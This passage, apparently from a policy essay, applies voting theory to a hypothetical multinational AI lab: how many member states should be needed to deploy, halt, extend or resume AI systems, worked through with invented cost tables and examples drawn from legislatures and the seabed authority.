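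Strulovici describes two fears that discourage members from trying the risky option. One is the "loser trap", in which winners gain a majority and keep the option in place, so the losers cannot get out. The other is "winner frustration", in which a member finds that it benefits from the option but the others vote to go back.

Nine states deciding by simple majority can illustrate his formula for very fast learning. The old system is worth 1 a year to each state. The new one is worth 3 a year to a state that benefits and 0 to the others. Four states already know that they benefit, and each of the other five has a 10% chance. As soon as one of the five discovers that it benefits, the winners will have five votes and will keep the new system. That state gains 2 a year, but the remaining four lose an average of 0.7 a year each. Each of the five could be the state that gains, but each expects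 to lose on average, so they vote against even a short trial. They would agree only if their chance of benefiting were above one in six.

A state deciding alone would try the system at once, since it could return to the old system if it did not benefit. The group would gain as well, because even if the new system stayed forever, the nine states could expect a total of 13.5 a year, compared with 9 from the old one.

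Raising the threshold reduces the fear of being trapped in the new system but increases the fear of losing it. If the system needs all nine votes, no state can be trapped, but a state that benefits will probably not be able to keep it. Strulovici proves that no fixed threshold is best in every case. A threshold that rises over time on a schedule agreed in advance can produce the best result for the group. If the new system is worth keeping, more and more members should discover that they benefit, so requiring more votes to continue should end only the trials that are not worth continuing.

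For a joint lab, this suggests approving a limited release with few votes and requiring more at each renewal. But members don't bargain in Strulovici's model, so it leaves out the leverage a holdout gains at late renewals. Another reason for caution is that when Freer, Martinelli and Wang tested a simple model of this kind in the laboratory (*Collective experimentation*, 2020), simple majority did better than the rule that was best in theory, which allowed no votes in the middle of the experiment.

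Strulovici's main model also assumes that news is good. News about a deployed AI system may more often be bad, such as a breach or an accident, with silence taken as a sign of safety. He finds that when news is bad, experiments can run too long as well as too short. If four of nine states have suffered serious breaches and the other five have not, the five may keep the system in use and disregard the four.

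### When waiting teaches the lab nothing

Delaying a release produces no evidence unless somebody tests the system in the meantime. Even then, some problems may appear only in use. For example, a closed test might not have reproduced the repeated blocks that preceded the Medicare breach. For such problems, a small, closely monitored release could teach the lab more than another six months of delay.

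A test is also useless if no result would change the decision. If six of nine states would deploy after any plausible finding, the €30 million spent on the test in the earlier example would be wasted. The charter could require a member that asks for more time to name the test it wants, when the test will end and what result would change its vote.

Sometimes the members already know their interests. If a new system will take business from a state's software companies this year, it will probably do so next year too. More time would not settle that state's objection, though compensation might. In Messner and Polborn's model, the best threshold gets closer to simple majority as members expect to learn less about their interests, and reaches it when they expect to learn nothing.

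Even useful tests eventually stop being worth their cost. In the earlier example, releasing a flawed system untested causes €120 million of expected damage. If each month of testing costs €10 million and catches half of the remaining flaws, the first month prevents €60 million of that damage, the second €30 million and the third €15 million. A fourth would prevent only €7.5 million, so the lab should stop after three. If a rival were close behind and each month of delay cost €20 million, the lab should stop after two.

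## Why can the best threshold for halting differ from the one for deploying?

If a system already in use is dangerous, it keeps doing damage while the members of a joint lab debate whether to halt it, whereas a system they have not yet deployed stays unreleased during the debate. A mistaken halt is also usually easier to fix than a mistaken deployment, because the lab can switch the system back on. Both differences favour a lower voting threshold for halting than for deploying. But a minority that can halt a system can also undo the vote that deployed it, so the lab has to choose the two thresholds together.

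### Cost curves for a halt

A member's external costs from halting are the losses it expects from halts that it voted against. If seven states rely on a new service and the other two can shut it down, the seven lose the service and the income from it until it restarts. Even if any single member can halt, a halt only returns the group to where it was before the deployment. Unless stopping does harm of its own, the loss lasts only as long as the halt. The external-cost curve for halting should therefore start much lower than the one for deployment.

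The decision costs of halting include the damage a system does while members look for enough votes. They also include the damage it does if members never find enough, because *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* counts the bargains a group fails to make among its decision costs. Suppose a service with a serious flaw does €1 billion of damage a week, and a warning sign has a 10% chance of being genuine. Each week of talks then costs €100 million in expected damage. If halting for a week costs €20 million in lost income, the lab should halt whenever the chance of a genuine flaw is above 2%, even though most of its halts would be false alarms.

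Suppose one member of a nine-member lab faces external costs from halting of 20(1 − *k*/9)² and decision costs of 60(*k*/9)², where *k* is the number of votes needed to halt. These figures are invented, like those in the deployment example, where external costs started from 100 and the best threshold was six votes.

| Votes needed to halt (*k*) | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
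| 1 | 15.8 | 0.7 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 3.0 | **15.1** |
| 3 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 11.9 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 26.7 | 28.9 |

Requiring two votes to halt gives this member the lowest total cost, and requiring three is nearly as good. Requiring six, as for deployment, would almost double the total.

The best threshold drops from six votes to two only when both curves change. Starting from the deployment example, lowering only the external costs would bring it to four, and raising only the decision costs would leave it at six. Higher decision costs from delay lower the threshold only when the external costs of a mistaken halt are fairly low.

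Two votes is the best threshold for halting if the external-cost curve starts between 12 and about 23. If it starts below 12, one member should be able to halt alone, and if it starts between 23 and 38, the lab should require three votes. The shape of the curves also matters, as Nguyen warned. If each additional vote added the same delay, and decision costs therefore rose in a straight line to 60, one vote would again be the best threshold.

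A low threshold for halting also gives pessimists more power. Bostrom and colleagues' model gives the same chances for mistaken halts as for mistaken deployments. If a system's benefit is about as large as the typical error in a member's estimate, there is a 43% chance that at least two of nine members wrongly judge it harmful, a 16% chance that at least three do and a 4% chance that at least four do.

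Members also get many opportunities to halt a system, but the lab deploys it only once. If they judged it every quarter, with independent errors each time, the chance of at least one mistaken halt in a year would be 89% with a threshold of two, 50% with three and 15% with four. Real governments would repeat many of their earlier errors, so the chance should rise less than this over a year. Still, a member estimating its external costs from halting has to include every occasion on which the others could halt the system.

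### Two opponents against seven supporters

Suppose the charter uses the best threshold from each example, so that deploying a system takes six of the nine votes and halting it takes two. If seven states vote to deploy and two vote against, the two opponents can halt the system the next day. If they can also keep it halted, a deployment will last only if at least eight of the nine members accept it.

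In a lab with *n* members, a deployment needs *d* votes to pass. At least *n* − *h* + 1 members must also accept it, because otherwise its opponents have the *h* votes they need to halt it. The effective deployment threshold is the larger of *d* and *n* − *h* + 1. The next table applies this to a charter with a written deployment threshold of six. It adds the costs of halting to the costs from the deployment example at the effective threshold. All figures are rounded.

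| Halting threshold (*h*) | Effective deployment threshold | Deployment costs | Halting costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 40.0 | 16.5 | 56.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 26.2 | 15.1 | 41.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 19.6 | 15.6 | **35.1** |
| 4 | 6 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 37.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 41.5 |

If the lab could choose each threshold separately, a deployment threshold of six and a halting threshold of two would cost 34.1. The actual cost is 41.3, because any two opponents can halt a system, so deploying it takes as much bargaining as a deployment threshold of eight would. A halting threshold of three is better. The charter should then also raise the written deployment threshold to seven, since the lab would gain nothing by launching systems with six votes only for the other three members to withdraw them.

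Opposed groups cannot both win if the thresholds for deploying (*d*) and halting (*h*) add up to more than the number of members (*n*). With thresholds of six and two, both groups could win in a lab of nine, because they need only eight members between them. With thresholds of seven and three, they would need ten. Among the pairs that meet this condition, seven and three has the lowest cost at 35.1, followed by six and four at 37.0. Eight and two has a cost of 41.3.

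The condition also prevents members who opposed a deployment from halting it on their own. If deploying takes seven votes and halting takes three, at most two members can have opposed a deployment that passed, so they need at least one supporter to change its mind. If the two thresholds added up to 11, they would need at least two. When all members vote, a lab can therefore use the thresholds to set the minimum number of supporters who must change their minds before it reverses a deployment.

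Forethought's plan requires six of nine founders to approve a deployment. It also includes a kill switch to protect against a seizure of the data centres. If any one leader could use the switch and keep the machines off, every founder would in practice have a veto over ordinary releases, which the six-founder rule seems designed to avoid.

### How reliable is seven and three?

The example gives each member one vote. If votes have different weights, the two thresholds must add up to more than 100% of the total vote to prevent contradictory decisions. Forethought's draft treaty meets this condition if it is read as letting a simple majority halt a system, because two-thirds plus more than half exceeds 100%. But meeting the condition doesn't make the division of power fair. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could then withdraw a system that all the other members wanted to keep.

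The example also adds the costs of deploying and halting as if they were independent, but a lab that can halt quickly should lose less from a bad deployment. If the right to halt reduced the external costs of deployment by more than about 31%, thresholds of six and four would have a lower total cost than seven and three, assuming the same reduction under both pairs. A member should also avoid counting the same damage twice, as an external cost of the deployment and as a decision cost of a slow halt.

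Finally, the example assumes that members vote according to their judgement of the system. A government might instead threaten to halt a safe system unless it gets a data centre. With a halting threshold of three, if two members already oppose a system, any third member can decide whether to halt it, when customers and staff already depend on it. Other members' concessions to prevent a halt would add to the external costs of halting. If those costs started above about 34 instead of 20, thresholds of six and four would again have the lower total cost.

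The case for requiring seven votes to deploy and three to halt, rather than six and four, is weak because fairly small changes to the estimates reverse it. The case for setting the halting threshold below the deployment threshold is stronger, because three or four votes to halt still do better than five with the lower deployment costs or the higher halting costs in these variations.

### Mueller's objection to minority rules

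A threshold of three out of nine runs into Dennis Mueller's argument that no group should decide with less than half the votes. Mueller explains it in his chapter of Baake and Borck's *Public Economics and Public Choice* (2007). If *m* is the share of votes needed, a person chooses *m* to maximise

*p*(*m*)*u* − [1 − *p*(*m*)]*v* − *c*(*m*),

where *p* is the chance of being on the winning side, *u* the benefit of winning, *v* the harm from losing and *c* the decision costs.

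For some decisions, this calculation might put the best threshold below half. In those cases, Mueller recommends a simple majority because it is the lowest threshold that prevents contradictory decisions, such as approving street repairs and then cancelling them.

But Mueller's argument assumes that the same number of votes, *k*, can both start and stop something. The condition *d* + *h* > *n* then becomes 2*k* > *n*, so *k* has to be more than half of *n*, which is Mueller's rule. With separate thresholds, three of nine votes can be enough to halt if deployment takes seven, and the condition still holds. Buchanan and Tullock put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks simple majority is special, and Mueller meets it only for decisions that take the same number of votes to make and to reverse.

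His worry applies again when a lab has more than two options. Suppose nine states vote, and deployment takes six votes while halting takes four. Three states prefer a full release to a limited one, and a limited one to none. Another three prefer a limited release to none, and none to a full one. The last three prefer no release to a full one, and a full one to a limited one, because they think a limited release would give a few companies an unfair lead.

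Six states prefer a limited release to none, so the limited release passes. Six prefer a full release to a limited one, so the lab expands it. Six also prefer no release to a full one, so they halt the system, and the process can start again. Dougherty and colleagues report that Mueller saw such cycles as a further decision cost and relied on a result that thresholds of 64% or more avoid them. That result assumes that opinions vary smoothly across the group, but here the members form three separate camps. A deployment threshold of seven would prevent this cycle because the limited release would fail.

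### When neither side has enough votes

A lab with nine members could try to treat both sides equally by requiring seven votes to deploy and seven to halt. In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2003) call this a symmetrical special-majority rule. They argue that it removes the bias towards the status quo that people dislike in ordinary supermajority rules, but often produces no decision. Here, neither side would win if a system had between three and six supporters. The lab would then need a default, and the obvious one is to leave things as they are. A new system would stay undeployed, while an old one with the same support would keep running.

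Thresholds of seven and three always produce an answer if everyone votes, because a system has either at least seven supporters or at least three opponents. They favour keeping systems off, and Goodin and List note that critics call such biases arbitrary. In this example, the reason for the bias is that a member expects to lose less from a mistaken halt than from a mistaken deployment. A member that expects the opposite should object, because a rule that protects cautious states from eager ones necessarily gives the eager ones less protection.

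### What submajority rules are for

*Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) defends rules that let a minority change the status quo. Such rules are more common than people tend to think. In either house of the US Congress, one-fifth of the members present can force a vote in which each member's vote is recorded. Sixteen senators are enough to petition to end a debate. In some US states, a set minority of voters can force an election to recall an official, and a minority of members can often call an emergency session of an international organisation.

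In most of these cases, the minority can only make the majority discuss the question or vote on it openly. Vermeule argues that this accountability can benefit the whole institution. A brief halt could work the same way. If two states can stop a service for a week, the other seven will have to look at the evidence and take public responsibility for restarting it. A permanent halt would go much further than a recorded vote or an emergency session, because it would let the two states decide the outcome.

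One objection to letting a minority decide is that the majority can reverse the decision. Vermeule answers that other rules and norms can protect the minority's decision, or that the group can reserve submajority rules for decisions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as releasing information. The second answer does not suit halts, which do little harm to the outvoted members only because the lab can reverse them. A charter would therefore need to protect a halt from reversal for a set time.

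Vermeule's second answer does suit a right to information. Under an old rule in Congress, seven members of certain committees could require the government to disclose information to them. A joint lab could let any two states demand that its staff send the full safety test results to all nine. The majority could not take the results back once the other governments had read them, and the disclosure might persuade enough states to support a halt. Disclosure would also not interrupt the lab's work, so a state would find it less useful as a threat.

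The Supreme Court's Rule of Four shows how much a minority's power can depend on custom. According to *Interpreting Government Practices* (2025), four justices can ordinarily ensure that a case gets full written and oral argument, but the other five can dismiss it at any time, contrary to what Dougherty and colleagues assume.

On this account, the minority rule operates inside majority rule and works because the majority usually lets the case go ahead. A joint lab should not rely on similar restraint. Five justices lose some time when they hear a case they didn't want, but seven governments could lose a lot of money while a service is halted, and they would probably restart it as soon as the rules allowed.

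### Halts that expire

The US Senate gives a minority stronger power, since 41 of its 100 senators can block most bills indefinitely by refusing to end the debate. *Reforming the Filibuster* proposes letting them delay a bill or nomination for no more than a year. Its model is the British House of Lords, which can delay most bills from the elected House of Commons for at most a year. The delay would give the minority time to make its case, and the majority could then approve the bill or nomination if it still wanted to.

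A year would be a very long halt for an AI service, but a joint lab could use the same idea over a shorter period. Suppose the lab has nine voting members, and it takes six votes to deploy a system, two to halt it for up to 30 days, and four to extend the halt. Six and two add up to less than nine, so two opponents can interrupt a deployment that the other seven support, but they need two more votes to extend the halt. Six and four add up to more than nine, so a deployment and an extended halt cannot both have enough support. The condition *d* + *h* > *n* only has to hold for extended halts.

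With the earlier cost curves, thresholds of six to deploy and two to halt would cost 34.1 if two votes could not turn a halt into a veto, only about one less than thresholds of seven and three. But an expiry date should also reduce the external costs of mistaken halts. If it halved the external costs of halting, the best threshold for a brief halt would fall to one, and the cost of halting would fall from 15.1 to 8.6.

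These savings would be smaller if dangerous systems went back into use when the halts expired. If a month of testing finds half of all flaws, a 30-day halt of a flawed system has an even chance of ending before anyone finds the flaw. The length of a brief halt should therefore depend on how long a useful test takes, and members should get the results a few days before the halt ends, in time to vote on an extension.

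Having halts expire after 30 days does little if the same two states can halt the system again on day 31. With 12 halts, they could keep it off for nearly the whole year. The charter could prevent this by letting each member join only one brief halt a year. Two opponents could then stop the system for 30 days a year, and four opponents for 60. The nine members can form only four separate pairs, so together they could stop it for at most 120 days.

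A limit of one brief halt per member gives a government a reason to save its halt for a serious warning. It also avoids the disputes that a simpler limit of one per system would cause, because opponents would claim that every update had created a new system. But a state that used its halt on a weak suspicion in March could not join another brief halt in October, when it might have better evidence.

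The lab could reduce this problem in two ways. It could return the right to a brief halt to any member whose warning turned out to be correct, which would also reward careful judgement. It could also let any four members halt a system at any time, even if they had used their brief halts. This would give them no new power, because four members can already make a halt last.

### Letting experts halt first

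Even with a low threshold, governments may act too slowly. If two of them need two weeks to study a warning and agree on a halt, the service in the earlier example would cause an expected €200 million of damage in the meantime. A technical body that could stop the service at once would prevent that damage at a cost of €40 million in lost income. Such a body would also make a very low threshold for governments less useful, because the system would already be off when they voted.

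Draft rules from the International Seabed Authority (2024), the intergovernmental body that regulates mining of the international seabed, use a similar sequence. They start with temporary measures that take effect immediately. The authority's secretary-general then reports on the incident, and an expert commission uses the evidence to recommend a response. The Council, which represents member states, considers the recommendations and may issue emergency orders. These can include suspending operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, according to *Towards the Abyss*, a report on seabed mining.

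Each step takes longer than the one before and involves more political authority. The draft rules also require member states to make their companies and ships obey the temporary measures. A joint lab would need a similar rule, because an order to halt achieves little if the company that runs the data centre can ignore it until the governments meet.

In November 2023, the secretary-general of the International Seabed Authority used a power to order immediate measures so that a contractor could continue exploration work at sea, which Greenpeace activists were disrupting. According to the Authority, the secretary-general reported to the Council a week later, acknowledging that the measures had been insufficient and that the Council was ultimately responsible for supervision. Greenpeace reportedly stopped the same day.

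The case is evidence that an official can act before states vote and can report to them quickly, but not that an official would shut down a project its members were paying for. A charter for a joint lab should state that the technical body may use its emergency power only to stop or restrict systems, so that nobody can use it to keep a system running over members' objections.

In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, new limits imposed under the emergency power lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them, and each Council member has a veto. If a joint lab with nine member states copied this rule, one state eager to deploy could veto an extension and put a suspect system back into use. Letting any four members extend the halt would protect cautious states better.

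Members would also have to decide who can dismiss the head of the technical body. In the draft treaty, the Council appoints this official for four years and can recall them. If a formal vote to resume took six of nine states, but five could replace the official right after an unpopular halt, those five could in effect restart the system. Dismissal should therefore need at least as many votes as resuming. The official might also be too cautious, because people would blame them more for a disaster than for lost income. This is another reason to limit the halts they can order alone.

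Some halts may need no decision. Law & Liberty's *Supermajority Rules, Submajority Rules, and the Regulation Freedom Amendment* contrasts voting rules with "categorical provisions", which grant a right or prohibit something. A lab's charter could prohibit it from running any system that had failed a particular security test. There would be no votes to collect and nobody to bribe or threaten. But the founders would have to describe the danger in advance, so the lab would still need votes on problems they failed to foresee.

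### How a halt ends

When a brief halt expires, the charter can make the system restart automatically unless four members vote to extend the halt, or it can keep the system off until six vote to resume. If all nine members vote on the last day, the two rules give the same result, because either at least four oppose restarting or at least six support it. But while governments are slow or undecided, the first rule lets the system run and the second keeps it off.

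In the earlier example, running the system for a week costs more than halting it for a week if the chance of a serious flaw is above 2%. The technical body could estimate this chance after its tests. If the estimate was still above 2%, the system would stay off until six members voted to resume. If it had fallen below 2%, the system would restart unless four members objected. The members would rely heavily on one estimate, but it would determine only whether the system ran while they deliberated, and they could overrule it with the usual number of votes.

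A government could still try to sell the sixth vote for resuming, just as it could for deploying. The supporters' bargaining position is weaker after a halt because they are losing income every week. The charter could help them by letting the system restart for existing customers only during the talks, if the technical body agreed.

Resuming should not take more votes than deploying did. If it took eight, any two members could halt a system and then refuse to restart it, which would bring back the effective deployment threshold of eight that the expiry date was meant to avoid. If it took only five, a system could return after a serious warning with less support than it needed before anyone had found a problem. The simplest choice is to require six votes for both, so that members have no reason to argue about whether a repaired system is the old one restarting or a new one that needs a fresh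 vote.

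## What if holding back also harms members?

If a lab with nine member states needs six votes to deploy a system, any four can block it even if the other five want it. The five might then lose the system's help in finding new drugs or repairing their hospital software. Buchanan and Tullock's definition of external costs excludes this loss because it covers what a group does over a member's objection, but not what a minority prevents the group from doing.

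Buchanan and Tullock's model does count this loss, but as a decision cost. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) explains that one advantage of an easier voting rule is that opponents are less likely to block a decision one favours. But Buchanan and Tullock expected decision costs to become severe only near unanimity, and their critics think that blocked decisions matter at much lower thresholds.

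### A railway carriage without a sign

In *Political Argument* (1965), the British philosopher Brian Barry described five strangers sharing a railway compartment with no sign saying whether smoking is allowed. Some want to smoke and the rest dislike smoke. Requiring everyone's consent to smoking would let one objector stop four people from smoking, while requiring everyone's consent to a ban would let one smoker make four people breathe smoke. Without a sign, nobody can claim that their preferred outcome is the normal one. Barry concluded, as Goodin and List report, that people with no grounds for a presumption either way must "surely abide by a simple majority".

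A deployment threshold of six out of nine makes holding back the default unless six members agree to deploy, so the members need a reason to favor that default. Goodin and List compare criminal and civil trials. Criminal courts presume innocence, and most people think they should. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, because neither party has a better claim to win by default. Publishing a model's weights is more like a criminal conviction, since a mistake could be impossible to undo. A service that the lab can withdraw within days is closer to a civil case.

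The default may also affect members differently. If the lab holds back a system, a state whose own companies sell something similar loses little, while a state without such companies has to go without or buy from abroad.

### When both mistakes cost the same

The American political scientist Douglas Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, used probabilities to compare how often people would get their way under different voting rules. If opposing a proposal that passes is exactly as bad as supporting one that fails, the best rule is a simple majority. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that no other rule does as well.

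The table applies their test to nine states, each with an independent 50% chance of favouring a release. It shows how often a given state would suffer each kind of mistake, rounded to the nearest whole percent.

| Votes needed | The release passes against its wishes | Others block a release it wants | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 7% | 39% |
| 5 | 18% | 18% | 36% |
| 6 | 7% | 32% | 39% |
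| 7 | 2% | 43% | 45% |
| 9 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A threshold of six is no better than four on this test. Unanimity eliminates unwanted releases, but it also blocks almost every release that a state wants.

The answer changes if an unwanted release harms a state more than blocking a release it wants does. Suppose it does *w* times as much harm. When exactly *k* of the nine states favour a release, blocking it harms *k* states and approving it harms 9 − *k*, so the release should pass if *k* is larger than *w*(9 − *k*). The best threshold is therefore six if *w* is between 1.25 and 2, seven if it is between 2 and 3.5, eight if it is between 3.5 and 8, and nine (unanimity) if it is above 8. These results hold even if the states do not vote independently, as long as each thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the nine positions.

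Founders could use these figures to question each other's proposals. A state that asks for unanimity should be able to explain why an unwanted release would be more than eight times as bad as missing a useful one, and for published weights it may have a good explanation. The same reasoning applies to halts. Requiring seven votes to deploy and three to halt fits the belief that running an unwanted system is between 2 and 3.5 times as bad as going without a wanted one. Requiring six votes to deploy and four to halt fits a ratio between 1.25 and 2.

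Rae's test leaves out bargaining, and the earlier deployment example may give too little weight to blocked releases. In that example, bargaining costs would have to more than double to lower the best threshold from six votes to five. A much smaller cost from blocked releases could have the same effect. If that cost follows the pattern in the table, five votes becomes best once it adds more than about 17 to a state's costs under unanimity. Blocked releases affect the threshold more because their cost rises quickly between five and six votes, whereas bargaining costs rise mostly near unanimity.

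### Can everyone have a right of consent?

Six years later, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae (1975) attacked the ideal of unanimity itself, arguing that no rule can give everybody a right of consent. A system is either in use or not, so if the members disagree about it, one side gets an outcome it did not accept. A group that required unanimity even for leaving things alone might find that it had "both refused to change policy and refused to keep it the same" (quoted in Goodin and List). A unanimity rule works only because it exempts one outcome from the need for consent.

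The outcome that takes effect when members disagree need not be the status quo. Rae notes that the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wanted parliaments to need unanimity to continue public spending as well as to increase it, so spending would stop if they disagreed. A lab that copied Wicksell would need nine votes at each review to keep a system running, so any member could turn it off. Under a unanimity rule that instead required nine votes for any change, any member could keep a running system on, and a worried state could not shut it down alone.

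In Rae's harshest example, unanimity would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat even if someone else's sick child needed food. Tullock (1975), in *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"*, cites research on redistribution that benefits everyone, which is possible if the rich care about the poor. He also points out that most redistribution in welfare states moves money between members of the middle class, so majority rule might not feed the child either. But his reply depends on the coat owner's generosity, and a state that needs a medical system cannot count on generosity from the states blocking it.

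Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, offer a broader defence. They accept that supermajority rules favour the status quo and so give more power to people who like it. But they argue that anyone who wants to override those people needs a standard for judging that a change is legitimate, and Buchanan doubted that any standard existed apart from agreement. This argument is convincing for changes to a charter but less so for a single release, where members may all accept that fewer deaths or breaches would be an improvement and disagree only about whether the system would achieve it.

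The dispute also matters less for a small lab than for a country. Rae calculates that if each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of being harmed, the chance that a policy harms nobody is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1,000 citizens and a 1% chance of harm to each, this is close to zero. With nine states, it is 91% if each has a 1% chance of harm and 39% if each has a 10% chance. Rae concedes that other voting rules can miss changes that would benefit everyone, so he does not show that a simple majority is always better.

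### Paying the states that would lose

Guttman (1998) objected in *Unanimity and majority rule* that unanimity can block projects that are worth much more than they cost. Suppose a release would earn eight states €100 million each and cost the ninth €50 million. At the constitutional stage, a state that is equally likely to be any of the nine expects to gain about €83 million, so it should want the release. But if all nine must agree, the ninth will refuse.

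Miller and Vanberg answer, much as Buchanan and Tullock would, that the eight could pay the ninth. If each contributed €10 million, the ninth would receive €80 million and everyone would be better off.

Dougherty and colleagues identify Guttman's standard for judging a project as the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, under which a project is worthwhile if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. According to Munger and Vanberg, Buchanan, by contrast, insisted that the winners actually compensate the losers and that the losers agree, because he thought only the losers could know how much compensation they needed.

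That ignorance can also prevent a worthwhile deal. Suppose a release would earn seven states a total of €1 billion. Each of the other two has an 80% chance of losing €100 million and a 20% chance of losing €600 million, and only that state knows which. The gains exceed the losses unless both would lose €600 million, so the release is worthwhile 96% of the time. The seven can make one final offer. Paying both states €600 million each would cost more than the release earns. The most profitable offer is €100 million each, which both accept only 64% of the time. In 32% of cases, a release that would benefit the group fails, even though no time is lost to bargaining.

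Compensation also depends on who has to pay. Suppose another release would earn five states a total of €5 billion and cost the other four €8 billion. If the release needs everyone's consent, it will not happen. If the five can go ahead on their own, the four would have to pay them at least €5 billion to stop. If the four are poor, they might not have the money, even though they would lose more than the five would gain.

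Buchanan and Tullock's argument about factory smoke has this problem. They claimed that if the factory's neighbours could not buy it out or agree on a compensation scheme, even with no organising costs, the harm was "only apparent and not real". Rae calls this analytically incorrect, and he seems right, because the smoke still harms a neighbour who has no money to pay.

States can probably compensate each other when the losses are small, easy to measure and easy to repair. If a release would force two governments to replace hospital software, the others can check the price of the replacement and pay the supplier directly. They can also offer computing time or a larger share of the lab's income, which may be easier to defend at home than sending cash to a foreign government. These offers would not help much if a government fears a permanent loss, such as losing control of its armed forces.

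Some states may also mistakenly vote against a release that would benefit them. Dougherty and colleagues give the example of a group whose members usually gain from a tax rule but misunderstand it and expect to lose. In some of their simulated cases, such errors cause high thresholds to block changes that would benefit everyone. Paying a mistaken state would get the release approved, but giving it better information would also work and would cost the others much less.

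A charter could also require members that vote against a release to pay part of the income the lab loses. This would discourage members from holding out when they do not fear the system, but it would also discourage a poor state with a serious worry. The lab could refund the payment if later tests confirmed the danger, but the poor state would still have to raise the money first.

### Rivals that do not stop

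Halting a system can harm members even if nobody in the lab is bargaining for money. They lose its income and its medical, scientific or commercial uses, and may fall behind a rival outside the lab. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt to the development of superintelligence, estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. The gap may have changed since.

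These estimates describe a pause by whole countries. A joint lab that stopped one training run would not stop private companies in its member states, so its lead could disappear sooner. If the lab had a six-month lead, a 30-day halt would use up about a sixth of it. Withdrawing a service would cost the lab income but need not slow the training of its next model. A lab behind its rivals would have no lead to lose, and its members could buy a rival's service during the halt. Members would then lose less from the halt, but it would also protect them less, because the rival's service might have the same flaw.

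One argument against halting is that less cautious companies could overtake the lab, and its members could then face more dangerous systems and have no vote on them. A long halt could also set back safety research, because researchers would have to test their ideas on older models, and some of the lab's engineers might leave for rivals. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so the lab might make a larger and less predictable jump when it resumed. The effect of better chips would be small for a short halt. If computing power per euro doubled every two and a half years, the same budget would buy about 15% more computing power after six months.

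A halt still prevents the harm the lab's own system would do, whatever its rivals decide. If an agent is breaking into hospital networks, turning it off protects those networks from that agent. Scher and colleagues also argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligent systems follow human values, so building one first would not make anyone safe. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

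Scher and colleagues do not think it would be enough for only the cautious to pause, so they propose a worldwide agreement. They admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead. It could also make authoritarian rule easier, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of that.

A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. A lab is six months ahead of a rival, which is equally likely to catch up at any time between four and eight months into a halt. If the lab continues, its system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Safety work during a halt would reduce that to 6%, but the rival's system has a 15% chance if it comes first. With a five-month halt, the rival has a 25% chance of coming first, and the overall risk falls from 10% to 8.25%. With a seven-month halt, the rival has a 75% chance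 of coming first, and the overall risk rises to 12.75%.

If the rival's system were no riskier than the lab's original one, a halt of any length would reduce the risk. If safety work achieved nothing, a halt long enough for the rival to overtake the lab would not be worthwhile. Members therefore need to estimate how much safer the lab's system would become and how much more dangerous the rival's would be, and they cannot infer either from the size of the lead.

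The lead would matter more if AI systems took over AI research. Scher and colleagues think such systems might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Two labs six months apart could then have very different abilities. That would make falling behind more harmful, but it would also increase the damage from continuing with a system that nobody could control.

### When a halt is expensive

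In the earlier halting example, a mistaken halt did fairly little harm, and two votes of nine gave the lowest total cost. Suppose instead that halts harm a member five times as much, so that external costs are 100(1 − *k*/9)², while decision costs remain at 60(*k*/9)².

| Votes needed to halt (*k*) | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.5 | 3.0 | 63.5 |
| 3 | 44.4 | 6.7 | 51.1 |
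| 4 | 30.9 | 11.9 | 42.7 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 38.3 |
| 6 | 11.1 | 26.7 | **37.8** |
| 7 | 4.9 | 36.3 | 41.2 |

The best halting threshold rises to six, the same as for deployment, although five is nearly as good. If the lab adopted six for both, a system with four or five supporters would stay as it was. Rae's criticism would apply, because neither side would have enough votes for the outcome it wanted.

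But the best threshold depends on the ratio between the two costs. If external costs start at *E* and decision costs rise to *D*, the best share of votes, before rounding, is *E*/(*E* + *D*). If *E* rises from 20 to 100 while *D* stays at 60, that share rises from 25% to 62.5%. If the damage from halting too slowly also rises fivefold, *D* becomes 300, the share returns to 25%, and the best threshold is again two votes.

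A government that mainly fears a rival thinks *E* has risen, while one that mainly fears the lab's own system thinks *D* has. A more capable system may raise both, so a faster race does not automatically justify a higher halting threshold.

The lab could use different estimates for different halts. Withdrawing a flawed service for a month may have costs close to those in the original example, so two or three votes might be enough. Stopping a major training run for half a year could have much higher costs, so five or six votes might be better.

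A charter could also require more votes to continue a halt the longer it lasts. In the example with the rival, the first four months carry no risk of losing the lead, and each of the next four adds 25 percentage points to that risk. The charter should count the total time lost across all halts, because six separate 30-day halts could use up as much of the lead as one 180-day halt.

### Joining, staying and leaving

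A state that dislikes a lab's thresholds may prefer to develop AI alone. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* diagrams this choice with a horizontal line for the cost of acting privately and a U-shaped curve for the total cost of acting together. A state should join only if the threshold lies where the curve is below the line.

The next table uses the totals from the deployment example to find this range for states with different prospects on their own.

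| Expected loss from acting alone | Deployment thresholds under which the state would join |
|---|---|
| 18 | None |
| 22 | 6 or 7 |
| 30 | 5 to 8 |
| 45 | 3 to 9 |

A state with strong AI companies might expect to lose only 22 on its own, while a state with none might expect to lose 45. The first would reject a threshold of five and the second would accept it, so founders that need both states should choose six or seven. A powerful outside rival could widen the range of thresholds each state would accept, because each would find it harder to keep up alone.

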